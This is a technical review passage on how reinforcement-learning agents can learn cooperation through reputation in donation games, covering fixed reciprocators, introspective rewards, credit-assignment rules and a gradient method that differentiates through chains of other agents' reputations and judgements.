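In a population of ten, each learner has nine possible partners. One reciprocator gives $x = 1/9 \approx 0.11$, which is too few, and two give $x = 2/9 \approx 0.22$, which is just enough. This match is an inference from the payoffs, not a result of the paper, which attributes the threshold to how much defection learners can get away with and to less variable outcomes. The match is also loose, because with ten agents the share can only change in steps of a tenth. Varying the benefit would be a better check. At $b/c = 10$ one reciprocator in ten should be enough, and at $b/c = 2.5$ it should take four.

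If the calculation is right, the reciprocators changed the incentives, not the learning method. Below the threshold, even a learner with perfect estimates would refuse everyone. Above it, maintaining a good reputation gives a higher return whatever the other learners do, and ordinary Q-learners can learn this. As each learner starts to discriminate, $x$ rises for the rest, which would explain why the change was so sudden.

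The number of fixed agents has to grow with the population, though, so a system of 10,000 learners would need about 2,000. Anastassacos and colleagues note that this may be cheap with software bots but impractical where the agents have to be physically present. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) applied the idea to a public goods game, where members of a group pay into a common pot, and varied the proportion of these "steering" agents.

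### Rewarding agents for how they would treat themselves

After each encounter, the second remedy also gives an agent part of what it would have earned by playing against a copy of itself. Anastassacos and colleagues call this introspection. The imagined encounter does not affect anyone's reputation. The paper is inconsistent about the weight $\alpha$. The formula applies it to the ordinary payoff, but the discussion treats a larger $\alpha$ as more introspection. The paper also gives the best value once as 0.8 and once as 0.6.

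Write $w$ for the weight on introspection, to avoid the ambiguity, and take a partner who carries the same label as the agent. Helping this partner costs $c$ in the real encounter. In the imagined one both copies help, and the agent gains $b - c$. The net change in reward is

$$-(1-w)\,c + w\,(b-c) = wb - c,$$

which is positive when $w > c/b$, or 0.2 in these experiments. Above that weight, helping someone with one's own label pays at once and the learner no longer has to discover any delayed benefit. The authors themselves point out that introspection works like a tendency for similar agents to meet each other, and a share $w$ of encounters with one's own copy would give the same condition.

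Introspection alone raised cooperation to at most 75%. Nearly 90% of the learned strategies then responded to reputation, but they were sometimes divided between the usual convention and the mirrored one. The calculation suggests this is because the extra reward favours helping agents with one's own label, whichever label that is. Combining introspection with 5% reciprocators resolved the division and raised cooperation to at least 90%. Settling the meaning of a label therefore took far fewer fixed agents than making helping worthwhile.

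The problem gets harder when the agents also have to learn how to judge. In a further experiment, a randomly chosen third agent labelled both parties after each encounter. Judges received no reward for judging, so they could learn the value of informative labels only through the labels' later effects on their own rewards as players. Without help, the population quickly learned to refuse everyone, so the labels carried no useful information. When half of the agents were fixed reciprocators, the learners reached only 30% cooperation. Adding introspection raised this to 80%.

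In about three quarters of cases, these agents settled on image scoring combined with discriminating. Anastassacos and colleagues call this combination a stable equilibrium. Under the exact test given earlier, however, discriminating is never strictly better than the alternatives when everyone uses image scoring, so it is more likely that the agents kept to the combination because of the fixed half of the population and the introspective reward.

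### Did the learners know their own reputation?

The equilibrium explanation assumes that the learners could have recognised the value of a good reputation if it had any. Their ability to do so depended on what their Q-tables contained, which the paper describes in two different ways. When Anastassacos and colleagues define the game, they let agents decide based on their own reputation and their partner's, which allows 16 strategies. When they describe the learning method, they write that "states correspond to opponents' reputations", which is the version the worked example used.

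A learner that sees only its partner's label can follow only four of the 16 strategies: refuse everyone, help everyone, help only the good, and help only the bad. The authors discuss only these four by number, so the smaller state looks more likely, although learners with the larger state could have ended up with the same strategies.

The explanation depends on whether the tables included the agents' own reputation. If they didn't, the one-step targets had the bias shown in the worked example, and better coordination would not have removed it. The results with fixed reciprocators seem to rule this out, because learners surrounded by enough of them did learn to discriminate, and they shouldn't have if their targets never reflected the benefit of a good reputation.

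A result in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* weakens that argument. It concerns two Q-learners that play a single donation game over and over with no reputation, no memory and no state at all. Refusing is the only proper equilibrium. Yet if both start with sufficiently optimistic values and explore rarely enough, they can go on helping each other most of the time. This happens when the exploration rate $\varepsilon$ satisfies

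$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{c/b}.$$

This happens because a learner updates the action it currently prefers much more often than the other one. While both agents prefer helping, the estimated value of refusing slowly rises, since an agent that occasionally refuses still receives help and gives up nothing in return. Eventually refusing looks better and both switch. Both then earn very little, and because they refuse in nearly every round, the estimated value of refusing falls fast. The estimated value of helping has hardly been updated and is still high, so they switch back. With little exploration, they spend nearly all their time helping, and this doesn't depend on knowing the consequences of an act.

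Fixed reciprocators could produce the same cycle in a learner that doesn't see its own reputation. When it switches to refusing, its label turns bad, the reciprocators stop helping, and the value of refusing drops. If the partners it meets are in good standing and a share $x$ of them reciprocates, the equations are the same as for the two Q-learners, with $xb$ in place of $b$. Sustained helping then requires

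$$x > \frac{c}{b\,(1-\varepsilon)^2},$$

which is about 0.25 for $b/c = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. (This extension is again an inference.) A learner with complete information needs about 0.20. The two thresholds are too close for the observed 20% to decide between them, given how simplified both calculations are.

The original failure has two possible explanations, and both could be true. The population may have been stuck in a bad equilibrium, or the learners may have been unable to represent the good one. A test with more exploration, which no one has yet run, would separate them. If all of a learner's partners were fixed reciprocators and it explored 60% of the time, the cycle would break down, because at $b/c = 5$ it survives only up to about 55% exploration. A learner whose state included its own reputation should still come to prefer helping good partners.

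### Crediting the last act as donor

Smit and Santos avoid the question of state by deciding in advance which act a donation should count towards. Their game is one-sided. They divide the 50 agents into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5 to find out whether cooperation would be fair as well as frequent. An agent's table has an entry for each combination of the recipient's group relation $k$ (same group or different), the recipient's standing $s$ and the action $a$ (1 for helping, 0 for refusing), but none for the agent's own reputation.

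After each encounter, both agents update one entry. The donor $i$ records what it paid:

$$Q_i[k,s,a] \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i[k,s,a] - \alpha\,a\,c.$$

The recipient $j$ looks up its own most recent act as donor, $\hat a$, and the kind of recipient it was dealing with at the time, $(\hat k,\hat s)$. It records what it has just received under that entry:

$$Q_j[\hat k,\hat s,\hat a] \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_j[\hat k,\hat s,\hat a] + \alpha\,a\,b.$$

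Here $\alpha = 0.1$ is the learning rate. The update has no discount factor and no estimate of the next state's value. A recipient that gets nothing still updates the entry, which shrinks by a tenth.

Suppose an act earns a label that leads donors to help with probability $h$. Between two turns as donor, an agent is a recipient once on average. The entry for that act therefore receives about as many updates towards $-ac$ as towards $b$ times the help received, and it settles around

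$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(-a\,c + b\,h).$$

This is half of the act's true undiscounted return, and halving every entry doesn't change which action looks better. With $b = 5$, $c = 1$ and partners who discriminate perfectly, helping a good recipient has a value of 2 and refusing one has a value of 0. The learner doesn't need to know its own reputation to get the right answer, because its last act indicates what that reputation should be.

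With averaged reputations, as noted earlier, the rule misses part of the benefit. Suppose that a reputation is the average of the last $n$ judgements and that the chance of being helped rises in proportion to it. Each act then makes up $1/n$ of the reputation for $n$ turns. The full benefit is the same as before, but only the first of those turns counts towards the act that earned it. The rest goes to later acts, which receive it whether they were helpful or not, so it makes no difference to their comparison. The learned advantage of helping is proportional to

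$$\frac{b}{n} - c$$

instead of $b - c$. At $b/c = 5$, a learner facing an average of six judgements would refuse everyone although helping returned five times its cost. A seller's star rating, averaged over hundreds of sales, would be a hopeless case for this method. Rules that take the donor's previous reputation into account cause a similar problem, because an act then also affects how observers judge the next one.

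Smit and Santos ran 50 simulations of 250,000 encounters for each assessment rule, with errors in 1% of acts and judgements. The table gives cooperation at $b/c = 10$ when the same rule applied within and between groups. The first results column shows cooperation in the most cooperative stable state found by analysis, and the second shows the average the learners reached. Under Shunning, an agent is judged good only for helping a recipient in good standing.

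| Rule | Stable state | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 97% | 65% |
| Simple Standing | 97% | 9% |
| Shunning | 33% | 12% |
| Image scoring | 0% | 10% |

Exploration alone would produce about 5% cooperation if the random choices were evenly divided, so the last three rules barely worked. Under Stern Judging, most runs reached high cooperation, but the rest brought the average down. The rule for encounters within a group mattered most. When that rule was Stern Judging, cooperation stayed between 60% and 72% whatever rule applied between groups, while under Simple Standing it never exceeded 16%.

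The result for Simple Standing is surprising because in theory the rule supports as much cooperation as Stern Judging. Smit and Santos conclude that independent learners need a strict rule, and that rules with equally good stable states can differ in how many starting points lead to those states. Two features of the rules may contribute, although they tested neither. Under Stern Judging, the mirrored convention of helping only bad recipients also produces cooperation, and some of their populations did adopt it. Under Simple Standing, helping a bad recipient earns a good label, so a population following that convention soon stops helping its own helpers.

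The other feature is the size of the differences that agents must learn. Under Simple Standing, an agent gets a good label whether it helps a bad recipient or refuses, so the entries for these two actions differ only by half the cost, or 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1 and with benefits of 10 arriving irregularly, an entry typically fluctuates by more than 1. Many agents will therefore help bad recipients by mistake for long periods, which weakens the penalty for a bad reputation. Under Stern Judging, the difference is about 5.5 in a cooperative population, which is far too large for this noise to obscure.

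Even with Stern Judging, cooperation became less likely as the benefit fell, and it then depended heavily on the initial values in the Q-tables. Smit and Santos started some agents with values that made them discriminate, and at low $b/c$ the population needed a certain fraction of these agents to reach cooperation. These agents act much like fixed reciprocators, except that they can unlearn their strategy. This dependence is hard to attribute to missing information, since the learning rule credits the right act. It supports the view of Anastassacos and colleagues that a population can get stuck because too few agents respond to reputation.

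The group structure also tests how much responsive partners matter. Smit and Santos found that if the majority refuses everyone, the minority cannot stably cooperate, even among its own members. A minority agent meets another one in about a tenth of its encounters, so at $b/c = 5$ a good reputation is worth at most $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ times the cost of earning it. The set of stable states they found did not change up to $b/c = 10$, where the reputation's value would equal its cost.

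### Later models

Since then, *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) has used both methods as baselines for a new kind of learner. Chiva Gil, in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls scaling to large and diverse populations a basic unsolved challenge and studies whether indirect reciprocity can help.

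Several models of agents on a grid include reputation in the reward. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), an agent's reward is a weighted sum of its payoff and its own reputation. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does the same and also lets agents explore more when their reputation is below their neighbours'. In both models, the learned values depend on the agent's own previous action and not on its partners' reputations, so an agent cannot learn to help only those in good standing. A good reputation raises an agent's reward through the formula itself, whether or not other agents respond to it.

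Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, use reputation less directly. Each agent plays with four neighbours, and their average reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1, determines how much weight the agent gives to their payoffs compared with its own. The Q-learner's reward is this weighted sum, although the authors write that the weighting does not directly reward cooperation. Helping costs $t$ and gives the neighbour $1+t$, where $t$ is the temptation to defect. It follows from the weights that helping raises the agent's immediate reward when the neighbours' average reputation exceeds $4t/(1+5t)$.

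At $t = 0.42$, the highest temptation at which the population always became fully cooperative, that limit is 0.54, and reputations started at an average of 0.5. At $t = 0.47$, some runs ended in cooperation and others in complete defection, depending on the random starting conditions. The population can still end up in either state, but the learners do not have to work out how anyone's judgement led to a reward.

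*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* keeps the original problem and gives the Q-learners both reputations, their own and their partner's. In a population of discriminators under image scoring, where agents see a partner's reputation with probability $q$ and otherwise assume that it is good, the learned value of helping a good partner exceeds that of refusing by

$$\gamma q b - c.$$

This holds when the agents must refuse bad partners, which removes the usual weakness of image scoring. With $b/c = 5$ and $q = 0.9$, simulated populations of 100 agents that began by refusing everyone switched to discriminating. The analysis also covers the "leading eight", pairs of assessment rule and strategy that earlier evolutionary work had found to be stable and highly cooperative, including Stern Judging and Simple Standing. When agents see reputations perfectly and rarely explore, all eight are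 stable for Q-learners if $\gamma > c/b$, and simulated learners that started by refusing everyone could reach each of them.

These learners therefore succeeded where those in the two earlier experiments mostly failed, including under Simple Standing. This may be because they knew their own reputation, but the experiments differ in other ways too. In the main simulations, the exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01 during training, and the learning rate was ten times that used by Anastassacos and colleagues. Nobody has yet run an experiment that changes only the learners' state.

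The learning rate could matter because refusing everyone remains an equilibrium in this model as well, and the learners escape from it by chance. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* analyses such escapes in a one-shot stag hunt in which mutual cooperation pays 4, mutual defection 1, defecting on a cooperator 2, and cooperating with a defector 0. For a batch of $B$ encounters per update, the rates of leaving the two equilibria are roughly

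$$\text{defection: } e^{-B/(16\alpha)}, \qquad \text{cooperation: } e^{-4B/\alpha}.$$

Noisy updates therefore move learners out of defection far more easily than out of cooperation. In simulations, small batches led to cooperation quickly, and large batches left the population defecting. Using more data per update, the usual remedy for a noisy estimate, makes defection harder to escape here, and so does lowering the learning rate. If the same scaling applied to the reputation game, the exponent for leaving defection would be ten times as large at the learning rate of 0.01 used by Anastassacos and colleagues as at a rate of 0.1, and 10,000 episodes might have been too few.

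## Differentiating through the chain of reputations

Smit and Santos's handwritten credit rule works when a reputation depends only on the last act. In May 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed a more general method, the reciprocity gradient, which carries the analytic gradient through any number of other agents' decisions.

### The influence attribution problem

The game is the donation game with amounts in place of yes-or-no choices. At each step, chance picks a donor $i$ and a recipient $j$ from a population of $N$ agents. The donor reads the recipient's reputation score $s^j$ and gives an amount between 0 and 1,

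$$a^{i\to j} = \pi^i(s^j),$$

which costs the donor $c$ times that amount and brings the recipient $b$ times that amount. The recipient then judges the gift. Its judgement $\sigma^{i\leftarrow j}$, also a number between 0 and 1, goes into the donor's public record. A fixed function turns the record into the donor's new score, for example by averaging the entries.

Every agent therefore has two policies, an action policy $\pi$ with parameters $\theta$ and a judging policy $\varphi$ with parameters $\eta$. The judging policy takes the gift as input and, under a rule like Stern Judging, the recipient's standing.

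A judgement doesn't change the judge's immediate payoff, but it can change its later payoffs. If $i$ marks down a stingy donor $k$, then $i$ will give $k$ less when they next meet, and so keep more for itself. If $k$ gives more when its own reputation is high, marking $k$ up may make it more generous to $i$. Other agents also treat $k$ according to its reputation, and $k$ judges them for how they treat it. One of them may later meet $i$ with a reputation that $i$ has indirectly changed.

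The learner's gifts also affect its later rewards through other agents' reputations, as in the chain from A to C. The influence attribution problem, as Lin and colleagues call it, is to account for all these branching paths whenever the learner chooses an act or a judgement.

To differentiate along the paths, the learner needs partners whose rules are smooth. For Stern Judging, Lin and colleagues use

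$$\varphi(a,s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\!\big(5(a-\tfrac12)\big)\,\tanh\!\big(5(s-\tfrac12)\big)\right],$$

where $a$ is the gift and $s$ the recipient's standing. A full gift earns a judgement of about 0.99 if the recipient's score is 1 and about 0.01 if it is 0. For a medium gift of $a=\tfrac12$, giving slightly more changes the judgement at a rate of about $+2.5$ in the first case and $-2.5$ in the second, so the rule keeps its change of sign. The rate is much lower for gifts near 0 or 1.

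### Averaging over random matches

Let the learner be agent $i$. Let $m$ be a full sequence of encounters, stating who gives to whom at each step, and $R_m$ the learner's return under that sequence. Chance draws the sequence without regard to what anybody does, so its probability $P(m)$ does not depend on the learner's parameters, and

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta^i} = \sum_m P(m)\,\frac{dR_m}{d\theta^i}.$$

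The learner can sample sequences, differentiate its return under each one and average the results. It doesn't need the score-function estimator's log-probabilities, because its parameters affect how much agents give but not the probability of any event.

Lin and colleagues then simplify further. At any step, a particular ordered pair meets with probability $1/N(N-1)$. They replace the actual encounters by this average and obtain

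$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta^i} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t\sum_{j\neq i}\left(-c\,\frac{d\pi^i(s_t^j)}{d\theta^i} + b\,\frac{d\pi^j(s_t^i)}{d\theta^i}\right).$$

This step in the derivation is valid only if the pair drawn at time step $t$ is independent of the reputations at that time, which depend on who met earlier. The pair is independent if each pair is drawn at random, regardless of earlier draws. But Lin and colleagues also use a round-robin, in which every ordered pair meets exactly once per episode. The pair drawn then also depends on who met earlier, so the derivation step is invalid.

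Two agents are enough to show this. The round-robin has two encounters, in random order. If agent 2 gives to agent 1 in the second encounter, agent 1 must have given in the first, so agent 1's gift is already on record when agent 2 decides. The averaged formula treats agent 1 as having given first only half the time, so it gives only half the true benefit.

With more agents the error is smaller. When $j$ gives to $i$ in a round-robin, that encounter cannot be among the earlier ones, so $i$ has made more gifts by then than the formula assumes, by a factor of

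$$\frac{N(N-1)}{N(N-1)-1}.$$

The factor is about 1.01 for ten agents and 1.2 for three, the number Lin and colleagues use in their round-robin. The mistake doesn't affect their learning method, which differentiates the return under the sequence that occurred. The method requires only the first of the two formulas, which holds for any schedule that the agents' behaviour cannot change.

### How a parameter enters a reputation

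The return contains the learner's own gifts, with a weight of $-c$, and the gifts it receives, with a weight of $b$. The derivative of its own gift has two parts:

$$\frac{d\pi^i(s^j)}{d\theta^i} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial\pi^i(s^j)}{\partial\theta^i}}_{\text{local}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial\pi^i(s^j)}{\partial s^j}\,\frac{ds^j}{d\theta^i}}_{\text{through reputation}}.$$

The local term is the change in the gift with all reputations held fixed. On its own, it would push every gift towards zero, because only the cost of giving would count. The second term accounts for how the learner's past conduct may have changed $j$'s reputation, and therefore the amount the learner now gives to $j$.

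A gift from $j$ to the learner has no local term, since $\theta^i$ is no part of $j$'s policy:

$$\frac{d\pi^j(s^i)}{d\theta^i} = \frac{\partial\pi^j(s^i)}{\partial s^i}\,\frac{ds^i}{d\theta^i}.$$

Any benefit the learner gets from giving must come through this expression. If $j$ ignores reputation, the first factor is zero and only the cost of giving remains.

An action parameter gets into the reputation system at a single point, the learner's own record, by way of three factors:

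$$\frac{\partial s^i}{\partial\theta^i} = \frac{\partial a^{i\to j}}{\partial\theta^i}\times\frac{\partial\sigma^{i\leftarrow j}}{\partial a^{i\to j}}\times\frac{\partial s^i}{\partial\sigma^{i\leftarrow j}}.$$

From left to right, the factors are the effect of the parameter on the gift, of the gift on $j$'s judgement, and of the judgement on the score. If the score is an average of the last $n$ judgements, the last factor is $1/n$. But each judgement stays in the average for $n$ of the learner's turns as donor, and the gradient adds up its effect over all of them. The gradient therefore includes the full benefit of a gift, whereas the rule of Smit and Santos would credit the gift with only $b/n$.

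A judging parameter needs two factors, because it acts on the judgement directly:

$$\frac{\partial s^k}{\partial\eta^i} = \frac{\partial\sigma^{k\leftarrow i}}{\partial\eta^i}\times\frac{\partial s^k}{\partial\sigma^{k\leftarrow i}}.$$

The learner's judging policy enters the record of every agent $k$ that the learner has judged, which can be all $N-1$ of the others, but never enters the learner's own record directly. Judging does not change the learner's immediate payoff, so the policy's gradient has no local term and consists entirely of effects on later gifts. Lin and colleagues measured this gradient as far smaller than the action policy's. When they train both policies together, they give the judging policy a learning rate 100 times higher.

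### From one reputation to another

Once a change has entered one reputation it can spread to others. The shortest step from $i$'s reputation to $j$'s is an encounter in which $j$ gives to $i$. Agent $j$ reads $s^i$, adjusts its gift, and receives a different judgement for it:

$$\frac{\partial s^j}{\partial s^i} = \frac{\partial a^{j\to i}}{\partial s^i}\times\frac{\partial\sigma^{j\leftarrow i}}{\partial a^{j\to i}}\times\frac{\partial s^j}{\partial\sigma^{j\leftarrow i}}.$$

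Under Stern Judging, $i$'s standing also affects the verdict on a gift, which adds a second product, $\frac{\partial s^j}{\partial\sigma^{j\leftarrow i}}\frac{\partial\sigma^{j\leftarrow i}}{\partial s^i}$. A rule that also depended on the donor's previous standing would add another.

Longer paths run through third agents. Lin and colleagues collect them in a recursion:

$$\frac{ds^j}{ds^i} = \frac{\partial s^j}{\partial s^i} + \sum_{k\neq i,j}\frac{\partial s^j}{\partial s^k}\,\frac{ds^k}{ds^i}.$$

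The first term is the direct step from $i$ to $j$. Each term in the sum multiplies the total influence of $i$ on some $k$, which the same equation defines, by the final step from $k$ to $j$. Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself gives a sum over paths from $i$ to $j$, where each path contributes the product of its steps.

The recursion that Lin and colleagues call exact is exact only if its reputations are indexed by time step. Reputations change during an episode, but the equation uses the single symbol $s^k$ for every value that $k$'s reputation takes. It therefore counts a path from $i$ through $k$ to $j$ even if $j$ met $k$ before the change reached $k$. It also omits a path that goes from $i$ to $k$, back to $i$, and then to $j$. Indexing each reputation by time step and summing over all agents, including $i$ and $j$, fixes both problems. The program already does this, because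 it stores each new score as a separate quantity.

### Why one backward pass is enough

The number of paths can be enormous. Suppose two agents take turns as donor and old judgements stay in the record. Each new score then depends on the donor's previous score and on the recipient's. The number of paths into it is the sum of the numbers into those two, as in the Fibonacci sequence. After 50 encounters, roughly the length of the episodes in some of Lin and colleagues' experiments, more than 20 billion paths lead from one agent's first score to the newest one.

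Backpropagation avoids listing them by working from the end of the episode to the beginning, keeping one number per reputation. $D(x)$ denotes the derivative of the learner's return with respect to a quantity $x$, including its effects on everything that happens afterwards. After the last encounter, $D$ is zero for every reputation, since nobody will read them again.

Now take an encounter in which donor $d$ gave $a$ to recipient $r$ and received the judgement $\sigma$. The program already has $D$ for the reputations after the encounter, so it can compute

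$$D(\sigma) = D(s^d)\,\frac{\partial s^d}{\partial\sigma}, \qquad D(a) = u + D(\sigma)\,\frac{\partial\sigma}{\partial a}.$$

Here $u$ is the gift's immediate effect on the learner's reward, which is $-c$ if the learner gave it, $b$ if the learner received it, and 0 otherwise. The program adds $D(a)\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial s^r} + D(\sigma)\,\frac{\partial\sigma}{\partial s^r}$ to the recipient's number and multiplies the donor's number by the share of the old score that survives in the new one. If the learner was the donor, the program also adds $D(a)\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta^i}$ to the gradient for the learner's action policy. If the learner was the recipient, it adds $D(\sigma)\,\frac{\partial\sigma}{\partial\eta^i}$ to the gradient for the learner's judging policy. It then moves to the previous encounter.

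Each encounter takes a small, fixed number of multiplications, so the computation grows with the length of the episode rather than the number of paths. Software such as PyTorch, which Lin and colleagues use, does this calculation automatically if the program keeps the whole episode in memory. The learner therefore updates its policies once per episode, not after every encounter.

When the learner is the donor, $D(a)$ is the whole value of giving slightly more in that encounter, with all later consequences included.

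The derivation extends beyond the donation game. If two agents act simultaneously and the learner's payoff is any smooth function $u^i(x,y)$ of its own act $x$ and its partner's act $y$, then $\partial u^i/\partial x$ replaces $-c$ and $\partial u^i/\partial y$ replaces $b$. For discrete acts, Lin and colleagues substitute a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax.

### Three agents and three encounters

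Lin and colleagues demonstrate the calculation on an episode with three agents and three encounters. Each agent has two small untrained networks, one for giving and one for judging. The judging networks take only the gift as input. A score is the latest judgement, every score starts at 0.5, and the payoffs are $b=2$ and $c=1$.

| Encounter | Donor | Recipient | Gift | Recipient's judgement of the donor |
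|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 0 | Agent 2 | 0.5030 | 0.3931 |
| 2 | Agent 1 | Agent 0 | 0.5591 | 0.4655 |
| 3 | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | 0.5002 | 0.5560 |

Agent 0 is the learner. Its return is $-0.5030 + 2\times 0.5591 - 0.5002 = 0.1150$.

Lin and colleagues list five channels from Agent 0's parameters to this return:

1. Agent 0's gift to Agent 2, which costs it something directly.
2. Agent 2's judgement of that gift, which becomes Agent 0's reputation.
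3. Agent 1's gift to Agent 0, which depends on that reputation.
4. Agent 0's judgement of Agent 1, which becomes Agent 1's reputation.
5. Agent 0's gift to Agent 1, which depends on Agent 1's reputation.

Some of these are links in the same path. Call the three gifts $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. Let $X$ be the rate at which the first gift changes the second, by way of Agent 2's judgement, and $Y$ the rate at which the second changes the third, by way of Agent 0's judgement. For a weight $w$ in Agent 0's action network,

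$$\frac{dR}{dw} = -\frac{\partial a_1}{\partial w} - \frac{\partial a_3}{\partial w} + (2 - Y)\,X\,\frac{\partial a_1}{\partial w}.$$

The first two terms are the local costs of Agent 0's two gifts. The $2X$ term is the benefit from a changed reputation. The $-YX$ term comes from the longest path, in which Agent 1 changes its gift, Agent 0 changes its judgement of Agent 1, and Agent 0 then gives Agent 1 a different amount.

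A weight in Agent 0's judging network affects the return only by changing Agent 1's reputation and so Agent 0's own last gift, because the episode ends before the judgement can have any other effect. Agent 0 gives 0.5030 to a recipient with a score of 0.5 and 0.5002 to one with a score of 0.4655, so its gift rises by about 0.08 per unit of reputation. The gradient would therefore push Agent 0 towards judging Agent 1 more harshly, since a lower score makes Agent 0's last gift smaller and its return higher.

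To test the automatic gradient, Lin and colleagues increased one weight in Agent 0's action network by $10^{-4}$, replayed the episode, and divided the change in return by $10^{-4}$. This gave a finite-difference estimate of 0.010133, about 1% above the automatic gradient of 0.010034, although the main text describes the two as matching "to float precision".

Rounding explains the gap. By default, PyTorch stores numbers between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about $6\times10^{-8}$. All three gifts lie in that range, so the computed return can change only by multiples of that step, and the finite-difference estimate can only be a multiple of about 0.000596. The reported 0.010133 is 17 times this amount, which is the multiple closest to 0.010034, so the two values agree as well as the test allows.

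However, the test would miss an error of up to about 3%, and the paths through reputation probably contribute less than that. If the other networks respond about as weakly as Agent 0's action network, $X$ is about $0.08^2 \approx 0.006$, and reputation changes the gradient by well under 1%. A program that left out reputation could have passed. A better test would measure how Agent 1's gift responds to Agent 0's weight, since that response depends on reputation alone. Lin and colleagues draw the computation graph for this derivative but report no numerical check of it. Automatic differentiation is reliable enough that an error is unlikely, but the agreement between the two numbers adds little evidence that the program is correct.

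### Replacing the partners with fitted models

In the demonstration, the program has access to every agent's network. A real learner would not know its partners' parameters, so Lin and colleagues have it build surrogate models from what it can observe. For each partner $j$ it fits one network $\hat\pi^j$ to the partner's gifts and another, $\hat\varphi^j$, to the partner's judgements, by minimising the average squared errors

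$$\big(\hat\pi^j - a^j\big)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \big(\hat\varphi^j - \sigma^j\big)^2.$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner plays a batch of episodes against its real partners. It records who met whom, along with the public gifts, scores and judgements, and discards records older than a set number of rounds.
2. It fits the surrogates to these records.
3. It freezes the surrogates. Their parameters stop changing, but derivatives can still pass through them from output to input.
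4. It replays the recorded sequences of encounters, with the surrogates in place of the partners and its own current policies in place of the ones it used at the time. It computes its return in this simulated episode, runs the backward pass and updates its policies. It does this several times before playing again.

Reusing the recorded encounters introduces no bias because nobody's policy affects who meets whom, which is also why the learner could average over them. The gifts and judgements do depend on the learner's policy, so the program recomputes them in every replay. Freezing the surrogates keeps the simulated game the same while the learner improves its policies.

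With the replays, the learner needs much less real play. In the experiment that trains both policies, it makes 10,000 policy updates from 1,000 real episodes. A laptop-class processor ran all the experiments in the paper in about eight hours.

The learner can also fit its surrogates before it starts to improve its policy. With partners who follow Stern Judging, Lin and colleagues have it play 100 episodes with random gifts, fit the surrogates to those episodes, and keep the surrogates fixed for the rest of training. The random gifts matter because a learner that has settled into a habit records only how its partners respond to that habit. Its surrogates then have no data on what would happen if it behaved differently, which the gradient is supposed to estimate. Squared error also measures only how closely a surrogate's outputs match the partner's, whereas the learner uses the surrogate's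 slopes.

The paper describes the data for the surrogates in two ways. In the main text, the learner fits each partner's surrogate to its own encounters with that partner. In the pseudocode, it also records what the partner does when meeting others. With random matching in a population of 30, only one in 29 of a partner's encounters is with the learner on average, so the second version provides far more data. It also shows how the partner treats agents whose reputations differ from the learner's, and the longer paths depend on this.

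With two surrogates per partner, each learner in a population of 30 needs 58 networks. Lin and colleagues therefore also test a version that uses one pair of networks for all partners and identifies each partner with a short learned vector. They say the number of parameters does not depend on population size. This is true of the networks, but each partner still needs its own vector.

### Earlier gradients through messages

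Researchers first passed derivatives between agents through the messages the agents send each other. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained teams of agents that share one reward. During training, a sender's message enters the receiver's network as a real number, and the derivative of the receiver's prediction error flows back to the sender. After training, the agents can send only discrete symbols, so the program rounds each message.

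A small example in the same paper shows what the derivative adds. The sender sees one random bit and the receiver another, and the team wins or loses 1 depending on both bits and the receiver's action. Until the two have a common code, every message earns 0 on average, so a sender that learns the value of each message from rewards has no reason to prefer one to another. The derivative depends on what the receiver saw and did, so its contributions do not cancel, and the sender can start to learn. In a harder task, agents had to send each other a digit one bit at a time. The gradient method learned an optimal code, while the version that learned from rewards alone failed.

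Lin and colleagues differ from this line of work more in their objective than in the chain through several agents, which they present as their main departure. The algorithm of Foerster and colleagues already passes derivatives through a series of messages between agents. Its sender, however, learns to improve the receiver's predictions, which suits a team but not an agent with interests of its own.

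Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the shared reward. In one of their test games, a professor writes letters about students to an employer. The professor gains from every hire, but the employer gains only from hiring strong students. The sender's update is proportional to the average of

$$W(s,a)\,\big[\nabla_\eta\log\varphi_\eta(\sigma\mid s,o) + \nabla_\eta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\sigma)\big],$$

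where $W$ is the value to the sender of the receiver's act $a$ in state $s$, $o$ is what the receiver observes, and $\sigma$ is the message. The second term in the brackets is the receiver's response to the message. This gradient passes through one receiver, still weights sampled acts by their value as the score-function estimator does, and requires access to the receiver's policy during training. The paper justifies that access by treating the receiver as a stand-in for any rational agent the sender might meet later.

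With a fixed receiver, an ordinary policy gradient for the message is unbiased, because the value of a message already averages over the receiver's responses. This was the case for donor A in the worked example. The paper also calls this gradient biased because it leaves out the receiver's act, which is incorrect when the receiver is fixed. Differentiating through the receiver can still make the estimate less noisy.

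*Backpropagation Through Agents* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) passes derivatives through actions instead of messages. The agents, which again share a reward, act in a fixed order. Each sees what the earlier ones did, and derivatives pass back from later agents to earlier ones. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) describes two general approaches to learning to communicate, one using rewards and the other using gradients from the receiver. It adds that many recent gradient methods handle discrete messages with biased estimators such as the Gumbel-softmax.

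Unlike these methods, the reciprocity gradient doesn't require a self-interested learner to have its partners' parameters, because reputations, gifts and judgements are all public and give the learner examples of every link in the chain.

### What the method assumes

Lin and colleagues limit their claims to one learner seeking the best response to a population whose ways of acting and judging are fixed. This is an easier problem than the one Anastassacos and colleagues studied, where every agent was learning.

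Fixed partners also simplify the derivative, because the learner does not have to predict how its acts will change what a partner learns. A reputation is an input to the partner's decision, so the learner needs to know only how that decision varies with the reputation.

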